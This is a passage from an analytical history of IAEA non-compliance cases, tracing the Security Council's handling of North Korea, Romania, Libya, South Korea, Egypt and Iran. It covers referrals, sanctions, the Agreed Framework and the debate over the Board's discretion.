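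North Korea had earlier invited the IAEA to see any site it liked, but it refused when the agency asked to go back and take samples. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allows when a state's information is inadequate. The agency had never demanded one at an undeclared site. North Korea objected that both places were military and that the IAEA was relying on another country's intelligence. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency answered that a site's military character did not exempt it if there was reason to think it relevant to safeguards. The Board looked at the pictures in a closed session, and on 25 February it endorsed the request without a vote and asked Blix to report back within a month.

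### The first referral

On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It said that the United States was making nuclear threats and that the IAEA's staff were biased. Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement would stay in force during the three-month notice period, but North Korea still refused to admit inspectors.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993. It also declared, under the provision described earlier for cases without proof of diversion, that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons, and it referred both findings to the Council. China and Libya voted against, while India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained, according to *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker, 1993). China was almost the only country with influence over North Korea.

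The Council did not adopt *Security Council resolution 825 (1993)* until 11 May, two months into the notice period. The vote was thirteen to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its obligations. Diplomats had worded the text to avoid a Chinese veto and left out any mention of sanctions, according to The Independent. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

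American negotiators then persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it was due to take effect. North Korea agreed to inspections of its declared sites but kept obstructing them, and for much of the next year it let the agency do little more than maintain cameras and seals. By December 1993 Blix was telling the Board that this limited access no longer gave any meaningful assurance that even the declared plants were being used peacefully.

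### The reactor core and the plan to strike

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which was the last good chance to reconstruct the reactor's history. If the fuel had been inside since 1986, as North Korea claimed, rods from known positions would show eight years of irradiation. If North Korea had replaced the core in 1989, they would show about five. The IAEA wanted to choose a few hundred rods for measurement. North Korea offered to let it sample them later, in the cooling pond, when nobody could tell which part of the core they had come from. The agency had expected the unloading to take at least two months, but crews working around the clock with a new machine removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June Blix told the Council that the measurements were no longer possible.

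Albright estimated that the discharged fuel held about 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five weapons. The United States began seeking sanctions, but had to redraft its proposal as a gradual series of steps because China and Japan objected. On 10 June the Board used the only penalty it controlled and suspended non-medical technical assistance, worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

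Meanwhile the Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the Yongbyon plant with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft. William Perry, then the defence secretary, believed the raid would succeed without spreading radiation. As he explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017), he decided against it because he expected North Korea to attack the South and feared a much larger war. He and Ashton Carter, then his assistant secretary, had also planned to mobilise hundreds of thousands of troops, as Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* reports. Iklé had expected punishments to be too weak to frighten a determined violator. In this case a severe punishment was available, but South Korea, which had broken no rule, would have suffered the consequences.

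Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in mid-June and met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. Kim agreed to freeze the programme while the two countries talked, and Washington dropped its push for sanctions. Kim died in July, and the talks resumed in August.

### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would stop its reactors and its reprocessing plant, let the IAEA monitor them and eventually dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making plutonium for bombs. They would cost about $4 billion, most of it paid by South Korea and Japan. Until the first reactor was ready, the consortium would supply heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year under the *Agreed Framework*. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Agreed Framework Text* (2021)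 shows that North Korea would finish dismantling its facilities only when the new reactors were complete, so each side kept something it could withhold.

North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before key nuclear components arrived. Fischer estimated that this delayed inspectors' access to the two waste sites by at least five to seven years. The agency had demanded a special inspection at an undeclared site for the first time, and the resulting deal postponed that inspection.

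Critics in the United States complained that North Korea was getting modern reactors, oil and better relations in exchange for stopping something it should never have started, and they thought other states would copy it. Some also argued that it would never let inspectors discover how much plutonium it had made. *A Nuclear Dilemma*, a January 2003 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the inspections should have begun by May 2002 and that the Clinton administration had led Pyongyang to think "full compliance" was negotiable. The IAEA's timetable supports that date. The agency calculated in 2000 that it needed three to four years to verify North Korea's initial report, and the first key reactor components were due in mid-2005, so North Korea would have had to start cooperating by mid-2002 at the latest. It had refused even to discuss the verification work in seventeen rounds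 of technical talks.

The case for the bargain rests on the plutonium that North Korea did not produce. One of the two large unfinished reactors was due for completion in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, or roughly 300 kilograms over seven years, if North Korea had finished it on time and run it well. North Korea completed neither reactor, and its entire plutonium stock in December 2020 was between 25 and 48 kilograms, according to *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021). Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, estimates that North Korea had no nuclear weapons at the end of 2000.

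That comparison seems to favour the agreement, even allowing for delays that North Korea's economy might have caused anyway. The agreement's supporters also replied to critics that nobody had offered a credible alternative that did not risk a war. But the freeze covered only the plants that inspectors could watch. In *The Crisis Last Time*, published in The New York Times, Perry and Ashton Carter acknowledged that American intelligence had suspected nuclear work elsewhere in the country, "suspicions that later proved correct".

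### Enrichment, expulsion and withdrawal

In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb that needs no reactor. Washington announced that the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, the CIA had seen large purchases of centrifuge materials in 2001. It thought a plant was at least three years from operating but could then produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year.

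The dispute over whether this broke the 1994 deal was partly about its text. Another article from the institute, *The Agreed Framework Is Dead, Long Live the Agreed Framework*, pointed out that the framework did not directly cover enrichment. But the framework did commit North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with the South, which forbade enrichment plants, and the IAEA Board held that a covert enrichment programme for weapons would also violate the safeguards agreement. Selig Harrison, in *Did North Korea Cheat?*, doubted that the evidence supported such a firm charge. In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon which it said held 2,000 centrifuges. This partly answers Harrison's doubt, but it does not establish how advanced the work was in 2002.

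The consortium stopped the oil deliveries from December 2002. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea announced the end of the freeze on 12 December, began cutting seals and disabling cameras on the 22nd, and ordered the inspectors out on the 27th. Carter and Perry warned in January that it could extract enough plutonium for about five bombs within weeks. The United States had reacted to a uranium plant that was years from working by removing the main restraint on plutonium that already existed in spent fuel stored in a pond. Hecker calls this the first of several missed chances, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hinge Points*, a review of his later book. The Bush administration's defenders could reply that rewarding a government caught cheating would have encouraged more cheating, but the administration had no other means of keeping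 the fuel where it was.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It had given the required three months' notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before it took effect, so it argued that only one more day was needed. Other parties to the treaty disputed this, and the parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. At a treaty meeting that spring, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the meeting would not have to decide whether North Korea was still a party.

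North Korea had now benefited twice from its right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1993 its threat to leave drew the United States into direct talks, and in 2003 leaving ended the obligations that inspectors had accused it of breaking. Withdrawal does not excuse violations a state committed while it was a party, so the Board still had grounds to act. On 12 February 2003 it found further non-compliance and referred North Korea to the Council a second time, by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council met on 9 April, three weeks after the invasion of Iraq began. China and Russia opposed even a statement of criticism, and the members expressed concern but took no action.

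### From the first finding to the first sanctions

China preferred negotiation and hosted talks among six countries from August 2003. North Korea reprocessed the spent fuel, announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and tested missiles in July 2006. In resolution 1695, the Council responded by telling states to block missile-related trade, but it did not invoke Chapter VII. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. On 14 October all fifteen members voted for resolution 1718, which imposed the first Chapter VII sanctions on North Korea. China and Russia insisted on limiting the resolution to measures short of force.

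The Council imposed sanctions thirteen years, six months and thirteen days after the Board's first finding. A blocked Council was only partly responsible for the delay. During the eight years of the freeze, the United States did not seek sanctions because it had chosen a bargain instead. The delay of three years and eight months after the second referral is harder to excuse. In that time North Korea turned fuel that the IAEA had been guarding into bomb material and helped Syria build a reactor. The inspectors' evidence about the 1992 declaration was good, and nobody on the Council seriously defended that declaration. China changed its vote on sanctions only after an explosion had made North Korea's weapons impossible to ignore.

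### Ten years of harder sanctions

The 2006 sanctions brought North Korea back to negotiations for a while, helped by an offer of fuel aid, and IAEA inspectors returned in July 2007 to watch Yongbyon shut down. They left in April 2009, when North Korea broke off cooperation after the Council condemned a rocket launch. It tested a second device that May. From then on, each major test brought another resolution, and every one of them passed unanimously. The main ones were:

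| Resolution | Date | What came before it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Wider arms ban, cargo inspections, a panel of experts |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports |
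| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | A ceiling on coal exports |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Long-range missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; limits on oil; no new permits for workers abroad |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Long-range missile test | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad to go home within two years |

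The early resolutions targeted weapons and the people who traded them. From 2016 the Council extended sanctions to the whole economy, and in 2018 North Korea's exports to China fell by almost nine-tenths. Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, stopped testing that year and went on to meet President Trump three times. At their second meeting, in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to close Yongbyon if the United States lifted the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017, which suggests that they were hurting North Korea. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon, and the talks failed.

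The Council had also promised in resolution 2397 to tighten the oil limits if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in 2022, and that May the United States proposed cutting the yearly limits by a quarter. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. It was the first veto on North Korean sanctions since the Council began imposing them in 2006. China argued that more pressure would make matters worse. Relations among the permanent members had also collapsed that February, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

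### The end of the panel of experts

Since 2009 a panel of experts had reported to the Council on smuggling, ship-to-ship oil transfers, hacking and banned labour. By the end it had eight members, including one from Russia and one from China. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. By early 2024 North Korea was supplying Russia with artillery shells and missiles for use in Ukraine, a trade that the Council's resolutions prohibited, and the panel had begun to look into it. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal, China abstained, and the other thirteen members voted in favour. Russia had asked for an expiry date on the sanctions, which the United States and its allies refused. The panel shut down at the end of April.

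Russia could end the panel with a single veto because the panel needed a fresh vote each year. A panel of experts on Iran was also vetoed in 2026. The sanctions have no expiry date, so lifting them takes a vote that the United States, Britain or France could veto, as with the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s. North Korea therefore remains under some of the strictest sanctions the Council has imposed, but no UN experts document who breaks them.

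Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Canada, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to replace the UN monitoring. The team issued a report on overseas labour on 16 September 2026, according to Reuters' *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026). It found about 100,000 North Korean workers in at least 17 countries, mostly in China and Russia, and some of them were making military drones in Russian factories. Pyongyang replied that its dealings with other countries are lawful and no business of a third party, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*.

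The Council had ordered states to send nearly all such workers home by December 2019. When it began restricting them in 2017, the American ambassador put their number at 93,000. Both figures are rough, but they are no evidence that the ban reduced the total.

Unlike the panel it replaced, the team has no Russian or Chinese members who can water down its reports. But it has no standing at the UN, and its members are all American allies, which gives other governments an easy reason to ignore it. In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the EU imposed new sanctions of their own, and the team's members and the EU urged the permanent members of the Council in particular to apply the existing ones (The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement*). North Korea's foreign ministry responded that sanctions would "never work" and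 would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state (Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)).

### The arsenal

Hecker and Serbin estimate that North Korea had material for four to six weapons in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that the country had assembled around 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. Its stockpile grew fastest while sanctions were being tightened, though nobody can know how much faster it would have grown without them.

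These estimates are uncertain mainly because of the uranium. Outsiders can judge plutonium production from a reactor's heat and steam, but an enrichment plant fits inside an ordinary-looking building. Hecker and Serbin estimated that North Korea had 650 to 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the end of 2020, but called the range highly uncertain. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, put the figure at up to 2,000 kilograms and said centrifuges were running at four sites. The IAEA has had no access to Yongbyon or anywhere else in North Korea since April 2009, according to its 2022 report, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace. It works from satellite images, and in June 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that a new building at Yongbyon resembled a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

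## Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt: violations that drew no punishment

Between 1992 and 2005 the IAEA confirmed that four other countries had hidden nuclear work from it. The UN Security Council punished none of them. The IAEA's Board reported Romania and Libya to the Council "for information", meaning it was not asking the Council to act. It did not report South Korea or Egypt, and it never declared either in non-compliance.

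### Romania

On 29 April 1992 the Romanian government asked the IAEA to carry out a special inspection. Staff reorganising a nuclear research institute at Pitești had found undeclared plutonium from the time of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler whom Romanians overthrew in 1989. His government had persuaded the IAEA to exempt a small amount of used reactor fuel from safeguards and had then extracted plutonium from it, though far less than the several kilograms a bomb needs. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992), inspectors confirmed that scientists had separated about 100 milligrams in December 1985.

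Hans Blix told the Board that safeguards could not be expected to detect such a small amount, but that states still had to declare it. The Board's chairman thanked the new government, said the Board was satisfied that Romania had corrected the matter, and asked Blix to inform the Council and the General Assembly. This met the Statute's requirement to report non-compliance. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that the agency gave the case little publicity. He quotes Mohamed ElBaradei's later remark that the Romanians wanted "to further discredit the former Communist president". Any penalty would have fallen on the new government, which had reported the violation itself.

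### Libya

Libya had been trying to build a nuclear bomb with centrifuges, uranium and weapon design documents bought through a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government opened secret talks with Britain and the United States, and that October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

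Inspectors were then allowed to go wherever they asked. Libya also agreed to act as if it were already bound by the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA had drawn up the protocol after its failure in Iraq. On 10 March 2004 the Board adopted a resolution, which Annan's *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (2004) passed on to the Council. The resolution found that Libya's past failures "constituted non-compliance", reported them "for information purposes only" and praised Libya for correcting them. In the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004), issued on 22 April, the members welcomed Libya's decision and hoped it would improve cooperation with Libya and "enhance the security of that country".

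Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department during these investigations, listed what Libya gained after it agreed to disarm. The United States stopped applying its Iran–Libya sanctions law to Libya in April 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in June 2006. France began discussing nuclear cooperation in 2005, and in January 2008 Libya took an elected seat on the UN Security Council. Disarming was not the only reason for these gains. Libya had been isolated partly because of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, for which it accepted responsibility in August 2003.

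The IAEA never reconstructed Libya's whole programme. In September 2008 it decided to treat Libya as a routine case, although it had not established the source of about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, called this "another detrimental precedent". Gaps in Iraq's old records had helped the United States and Britain argue for war, but the Board was willing to overlook gaps in Libya's because the government was cooperating and no major power wanted to reopen the case.

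### South Korea

In November 1997 the IAEA detected two particles of slightly irradiated uranium, with traces of plutonium, in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. South Korea did not admit to any plutonium work when the agency asked in 1999. In December 2002 and April 2003 it refused to let inspectors visit a laser research centre in Daejeon. It allowed a visit in March 2004 but no sampling, and still maintained that the laser work involved no nuclear material.

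South Korea's Additional Protocol, which required a much fuller declaration, came into force in February 2004. In that declaration, on 23 August, South Korea admitted that scientists at its state atomic research institute had enriched uranium in early 2000. They vaporised uranium metal, then used lasers tuned to uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to give those atoms an electric charge so that a plate could collect them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium, which is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. They produced 200 milligrams with an average enrichment of 10.2 per cent, and some of it reached 77 per cent. Bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. The sample contained less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts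 as enough for a bomb.

The plutonium experiment began in 1981, when scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in the Seoul reactor for 82 days. They dissolved it in April and May 1982, but South Korea's inventory report of 31 May listed it as still in the reactor. In 1983 South Korea told the IAEA that it had discarded the assembly without irradiating it. It later calculated that the assembly had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, and thought less than 40 milligrams had ended up in the solution.

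The government said its scientists had acted without its knowledge. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* says the scientists' institute did not tell the science ministry about the laser enrichment until late June 2004, and suggests the institute thought it could hide such a small amount. The government's account could explain the experiments, but it explains less well why the state sent false reports in the 1980s and turned inspectors away in 2002 and 2003, although officials may have been relying on what the institute told them. Even the August 2004 declaration left out some of the work to make uranium metal, which inspectors then uncovered.

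On 26 November 2004 the Board agreed on a statement by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, which the IAEA (2004) published. She described South Korea's failure to report the work as "of serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments were continuing. She also welcomed South Korea's "active cooperation". The Board did not vote on a finding. Goldschmidt also saw political motives. South Korean diplomats had lobbied hard, and their country was taking part in the six-country talks on North Korea's weapons. The Board had also not yet declared Iran in non-compliance for much more serious violations, which it did in September 2005.

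### Egypt

In 2004 the IAEA noticed that Egyptian scientists had published papers about nuclear work that Egypt had never declared. Egypt had not reported 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists had also irradiated and dissolved small amounts of uranium and thorium. These are steps towards extracting plutonium or uranium-233, but the scientists separated neither. Egypt said it had misunderstood what it had to report.

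ElBaradei reported to the Board in February 2005 that Egypt's repeated failures were "a matter of concern". The Board again settled for a chairman's statement, and this time it did not ask for the report to be published. Goldschmidt found no mention of Egypt in the agency's annual reports after the 2004 report, although the agency had not announced that it had finished checking. He added in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2009) that Egypt's atomic energy authority had told inspectors in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all the nuclear material in the country, which ElBaradei had left out of his report.

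The IAEA's Board treated South Korea and Egypt with the same leniency. South Korea's openness after August 2004 led the IAEA to conclude in its 2007 review that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Egypt, however, had still not accepted the Additional Protocol by August 2026, according to *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy figures.

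### The argument over the Board's discretion

Goldschmidt thought South Korea and Egypt were plainly in non-compliance. South Korea had worked with undeclared material for many years and had at first taken steps that looked like concealment. He argued that Egypt still had to declare experiments it had published, because otherwise any government with a secret programme could publish an article and claim a minor oversight. He also rejected the argument that the quantities were too small to matter, since Iran had used only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges and the Board had not considered that trivial. He worried most that each exception would help the next violator. Iran was already arguing that its referral had no legal basis because inspectors had never reported "non-compliance". ElBaradei's staff had stopped feeling obliged to use the word in 2003, so they had not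 used it for Libya either.

He proposed several standard responses:

- The Board would treat any special report on a single country as a report of non-compliance unless the report expressly ruled that out.
- It would go back and find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, praise their cooperation, and inform the Council without asking for action.
- The Council would decide in advance, under Chapter VII, that any state in non-compliance that failed to cooperate fully must suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction.
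- The Council would also decide in advance that withdrawing from the NPT after a finding was a threat to peace, and that the state must surrender the nuclear material and equipment it had received under safeguards.

The last two would have had the Council vote before a violation, when no permanent member had a particular ally to protect. But any permanent member could also veto a general rule, and might well do so if it could imagine the rule being used against an ally.

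Carlson rejected this approach as too rigid. In his view the Statute requires the Board to use its judgement, and sending the Council cases that pose no danger to peace would make a finding mean less. Australia had suggested guidelines in 2004, but the Board had not adopted any. Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, compared the cases on factors that the Board could weigh:

| Factor | Romania | Libya | South Korea | Egypt |
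|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion, or evidence of a weapons purpose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Possible weapons-related work | Planned | Yes | No | No |
| Undeclared production of fissile material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but none separated |
| Intention to scale up production | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Obstruction of inspectors | No | No | No | No |
| Board accepted that there was non-compliance | Yes | Yes | No | No |

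The pattern is reasonably consistent, so the Board's decisions were less arbitrary than Goldschmidt suggested. But several entries depend on what a government intended. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, the nuclear policy researcher James Acton (2009) argued that inspectors cannot assess intentions, so debating them leads to disputes that nobody can settle. Carlson's "no" for obstruction in South Korea is also generous, given the refused visits. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2009) summary of his remarks, Acton noted that the United States had said little in public about its ally's violations.

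Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, defends flexibility because he thinks no definition would settle the borderline cases and the IAEA needs room for solutions its founders did not foresee. Flexibility also gives governments a reason to admit violations. Romania and Libya both came forward and were thanked, and a South Korean official in 2004 could expect full disclosure to end the matter. If every admission led to a confrontation in the Security Council, a government that discovered its predecessor's secret laboratory might quietly demolish it instead.

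That is a good argument for leniency, but the Board can be lenient and still make a finding. It had recorded Romania's and Libya's violations while praising their governments, and it could have done the same for South Korea and Egypt. A finding does have drawbacks. Carlson mentions proposed fuel-supply guarantees that would exclude states in non-compliance, which would matter to a country with as many reactors as South Korea. Goldschmidt addressed another objection, that if every special report counted as an accusation, the agency's staff would bury awkward cases in the confidential annual review. He thought they would not risk a cover-up, but his own evidence about the Egyptian report casts doubt on that.

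His suggestion that the annual review name uncooperative states has better support. The review for 2000 named five states that had not agreed to give early notice of new facilities. A year later all but Iran had agreed, and neither the Board nor the Council had needed to vote.

### What 2011 did to the Libyan example

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised member states to use force to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour, and five abstained, including Russia and China. NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces for seven months, until rebels captured and killed him in October.

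The intervention was a response to the uprising, not to Libya's old nuclear programme. In 2003, President George W. Bush had offered leaders who disarmed "an open path to better relations", but no government had publicly guaranteed Gaddafi's safety. Still, other governments noticed that the two states that had negotiated Libya's disarmament were among those that led the bombing.

North Korea's foreign ministry said within days that the 2003 bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. After its nuclear test of January 2016, North Korea's state news agency cited Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as rulers who had given up their nuclear programmes and then been destroyed. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi in March 2011 for shipping his equipment to the West. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in July 2017 that the lesson of Libya was, unfortunately,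 never to give up nuclear weapons. In 2018 John Bolton, the US national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea, which angrily rejected the comparison. President Trump then said that he was not following that model, but that Kim Jong Un could expect Gaddafi's fate if he refused a deal.

North Korea had tested two nuclear devices before the Libyan war, and Iran had been enriching uranium for years, so Libya's example did not prompt either country to start. Libya was also far from having a working bomb in 2003, and it might have faced sanctions or an attack long before 2011 if it had continued its weapons programme. The example matters more to a government deciding whether to give up such a programme, because it has to consider how its former accusers will behave years later, when it has nothing left to trade. The Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Safety Nuclear Security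 Whither the IAEA* calls Libya a rare success for pressure and sanctions, and one that Gaddafi's fate makes unlikely to be repeated.

Gaddafi had not fully trusted the bargain either. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and had destroyed about half of its declared mustard gas when the work stopped in February 2011. That November the new authorities told the OPCW about chemical weapons that his government had never declared, including artillery shells filled with mustard gas.

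## Iran from 2002 to 2018: referral, sanctions and a deal

When the Board decided in November 2004 not to report South Korea to the UN Security Council, it had known about Iran's breaches for a year. It did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and it reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. Over the next four years the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran, four of them imposing sanctions, and no permanent member cast a veto. In 2015 the Council agreed to lift those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, with the snapback procedure available to restore them.

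### What inspectors established in 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei asked Iran about them in September, but a visit planned for October did not take place until February 2003. At Natanz he saw a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas to concentrate uranium-235, and a plant under construction for more than 50,000.

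Iran's 1976 safeguards terms required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material went in, so building the plants in secret was not in itself a breach. But Iran had broken its duty to report nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), which ElBaradei sent to the Board in June, reported that Iran had imported 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without declaring them. The uranium gas among them came from China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran argued that it did not have to report the shipment because it was below one "effective kilogram", which for natural uranium is ten tonnes. The agency replied that this threshold only decided which imports needed advance notice, and that Iran had to report all of them.

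A small shortage in that shipment proved more damaging. In March 2003 inspectors noticed that one of the gas cylinders was lighter than declared. Iranian officials blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms. In October Iran admitted that technicians had used the gas to test centrifuges in 1999 and 2002 at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran had at first kept inspectors out of the workshop. When it let them take samples there in August, they found walls removed and much of the building repainted.

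The particles of highly enriched uranium in the samples looked like the most damaging evidence. Iran said they had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. Pakistan lent the IAEA similar parts in 2005, and the comparison supported Iran's account, according to *Iran Restarts Uranium Conversion* in the Arms Control Association's magazine, Arms Control Today. Iran had bought the parts through the same Khan network that supplied Libya.

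On 10 November 2003 ElBaradei sent the Board a fuller report than the June one (IAEA, 2003). Iran had by then acknowledged 18 years of work on centrifuges and 12 on enrichment with lasers. It had also irradiated 7 kilograms of uranium oxide in a Tehran reactor and extracted a small amount of plutonium from 3 kilograms of it. ElBaradei wrote that Iran's policy of concealment had continued "until last month", but that there was "no evidence" so far of a link to a nuclear weapons programme. The United States complained that the "no evidence" statement was too lenient, while Iran's defenders relied on it for years.

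### Why the finding took until September 2005

These were breaches by any ordinary reading of the Statute, and the Board called them breaches on 26 November 2003. In its resolution (IAEA, 2003), the Board "strongly deplores" Iran's "failures and breaches" but does not use the word non-compliance, although the United States had wanted that finding. *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities*, in Arms Control Today, reports that several governments, including Germany's, had already assured Iran that the matter would stay with the IAEA in Vienna.

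That assurance was part of a bargain. On 21 October the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and to act as though the Additional Protocol were in force. According to NTI's *Iran and the IAEA*, they argued that Iran might go back on its cooperation if the Board pressed too hard. As a concession to the Americans, the Board promised to meet immediately and consider "all options" if "further serious Iranian failures" came to light. Inspectors found such a failure early in 2004, when they learned that Iran had left its work on a more advanced centrifuge out of its supposedly complete declaration. The Board deplored the omission but took no further action.

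The scope of the suspension was also unclear. Iran kept working at its conversion plant near Isfahan, which turns uranium ore concentrate into gas for centrifuges. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later told a closed meeting that technicians had gone on installing equipment there while he talked to the Europeans. A second agreement, signed in Paris on 15 November 2004, explicitly covered conversion. The text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004* (2004), calls the suspension "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". The suspension was to last while the two sides negotiated "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful.

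The two sides never agreed on what that phrase meant. The Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment altogether, while Iran offered to limit it, at first to about 3,000 centrifuges. In August 2005 the Europeans proposed guaranteed nuclear fuel, more trade and investment, and support for Iran's entry into the World Trade Organization (DW's *Crisis Looms as Iran Rejects EU Nuke Offer*). Four days before it received the offer, Iran had told the IAEA that it would restart work at Isfahan. It did so on 8 August, days after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president. Iran's foreign ministry objected that the European plan ignored the country's right to enrich uranium (Iran Watch's *Iran Officially Announces the Unacceptability of Europe's Plan*, 2005).

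The restart persuaded the Europeans to adopt the American position. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005). Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China were among those that abstained. The Europeans had first asked for an immediate referral to the Security Council but dropped the request to win votes. The resolution (IAEA, 2005) put off deciding the "timing and content" of any report to the Council.

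Security Council Report (2006), a research group that follows the Council, summarised the grounds for the finding as essentially Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment work. That refusal explains the timing of the vote, but the Board's legal ground was the breaches in ElBaradei's report of November 2003, which was by then 22 months old. Iran could therefore claim that the Board was punishing it for ending a voluntary measure, and the delay made the claim sound plausible. However, the Europeans' bargain had kept the centrifuges at Natanz idle for about two years and given inspectors wider access than Iran's safeguards agreement required. A finding in 2003 might have lost both, and the Council might have been no more willing to act than it had been over North Korea that spring.

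### The referral of February 2006

Russia used the extra months to propose that Iran enrich its uranium in a jointly owned plant on Russian soil. Iran wanted to keep at least a pilot plant of its own, and in January 2006 it broke the IAEA's seals and resumed centrifuge research. On 30 January the five permanent members and Germany agreed that the Board should report Iran to the Security Council, provided the Council took no action before the Board's March meeting. Paul Kerr, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, describes this as the compromise that secured Russian and Chinese votes.

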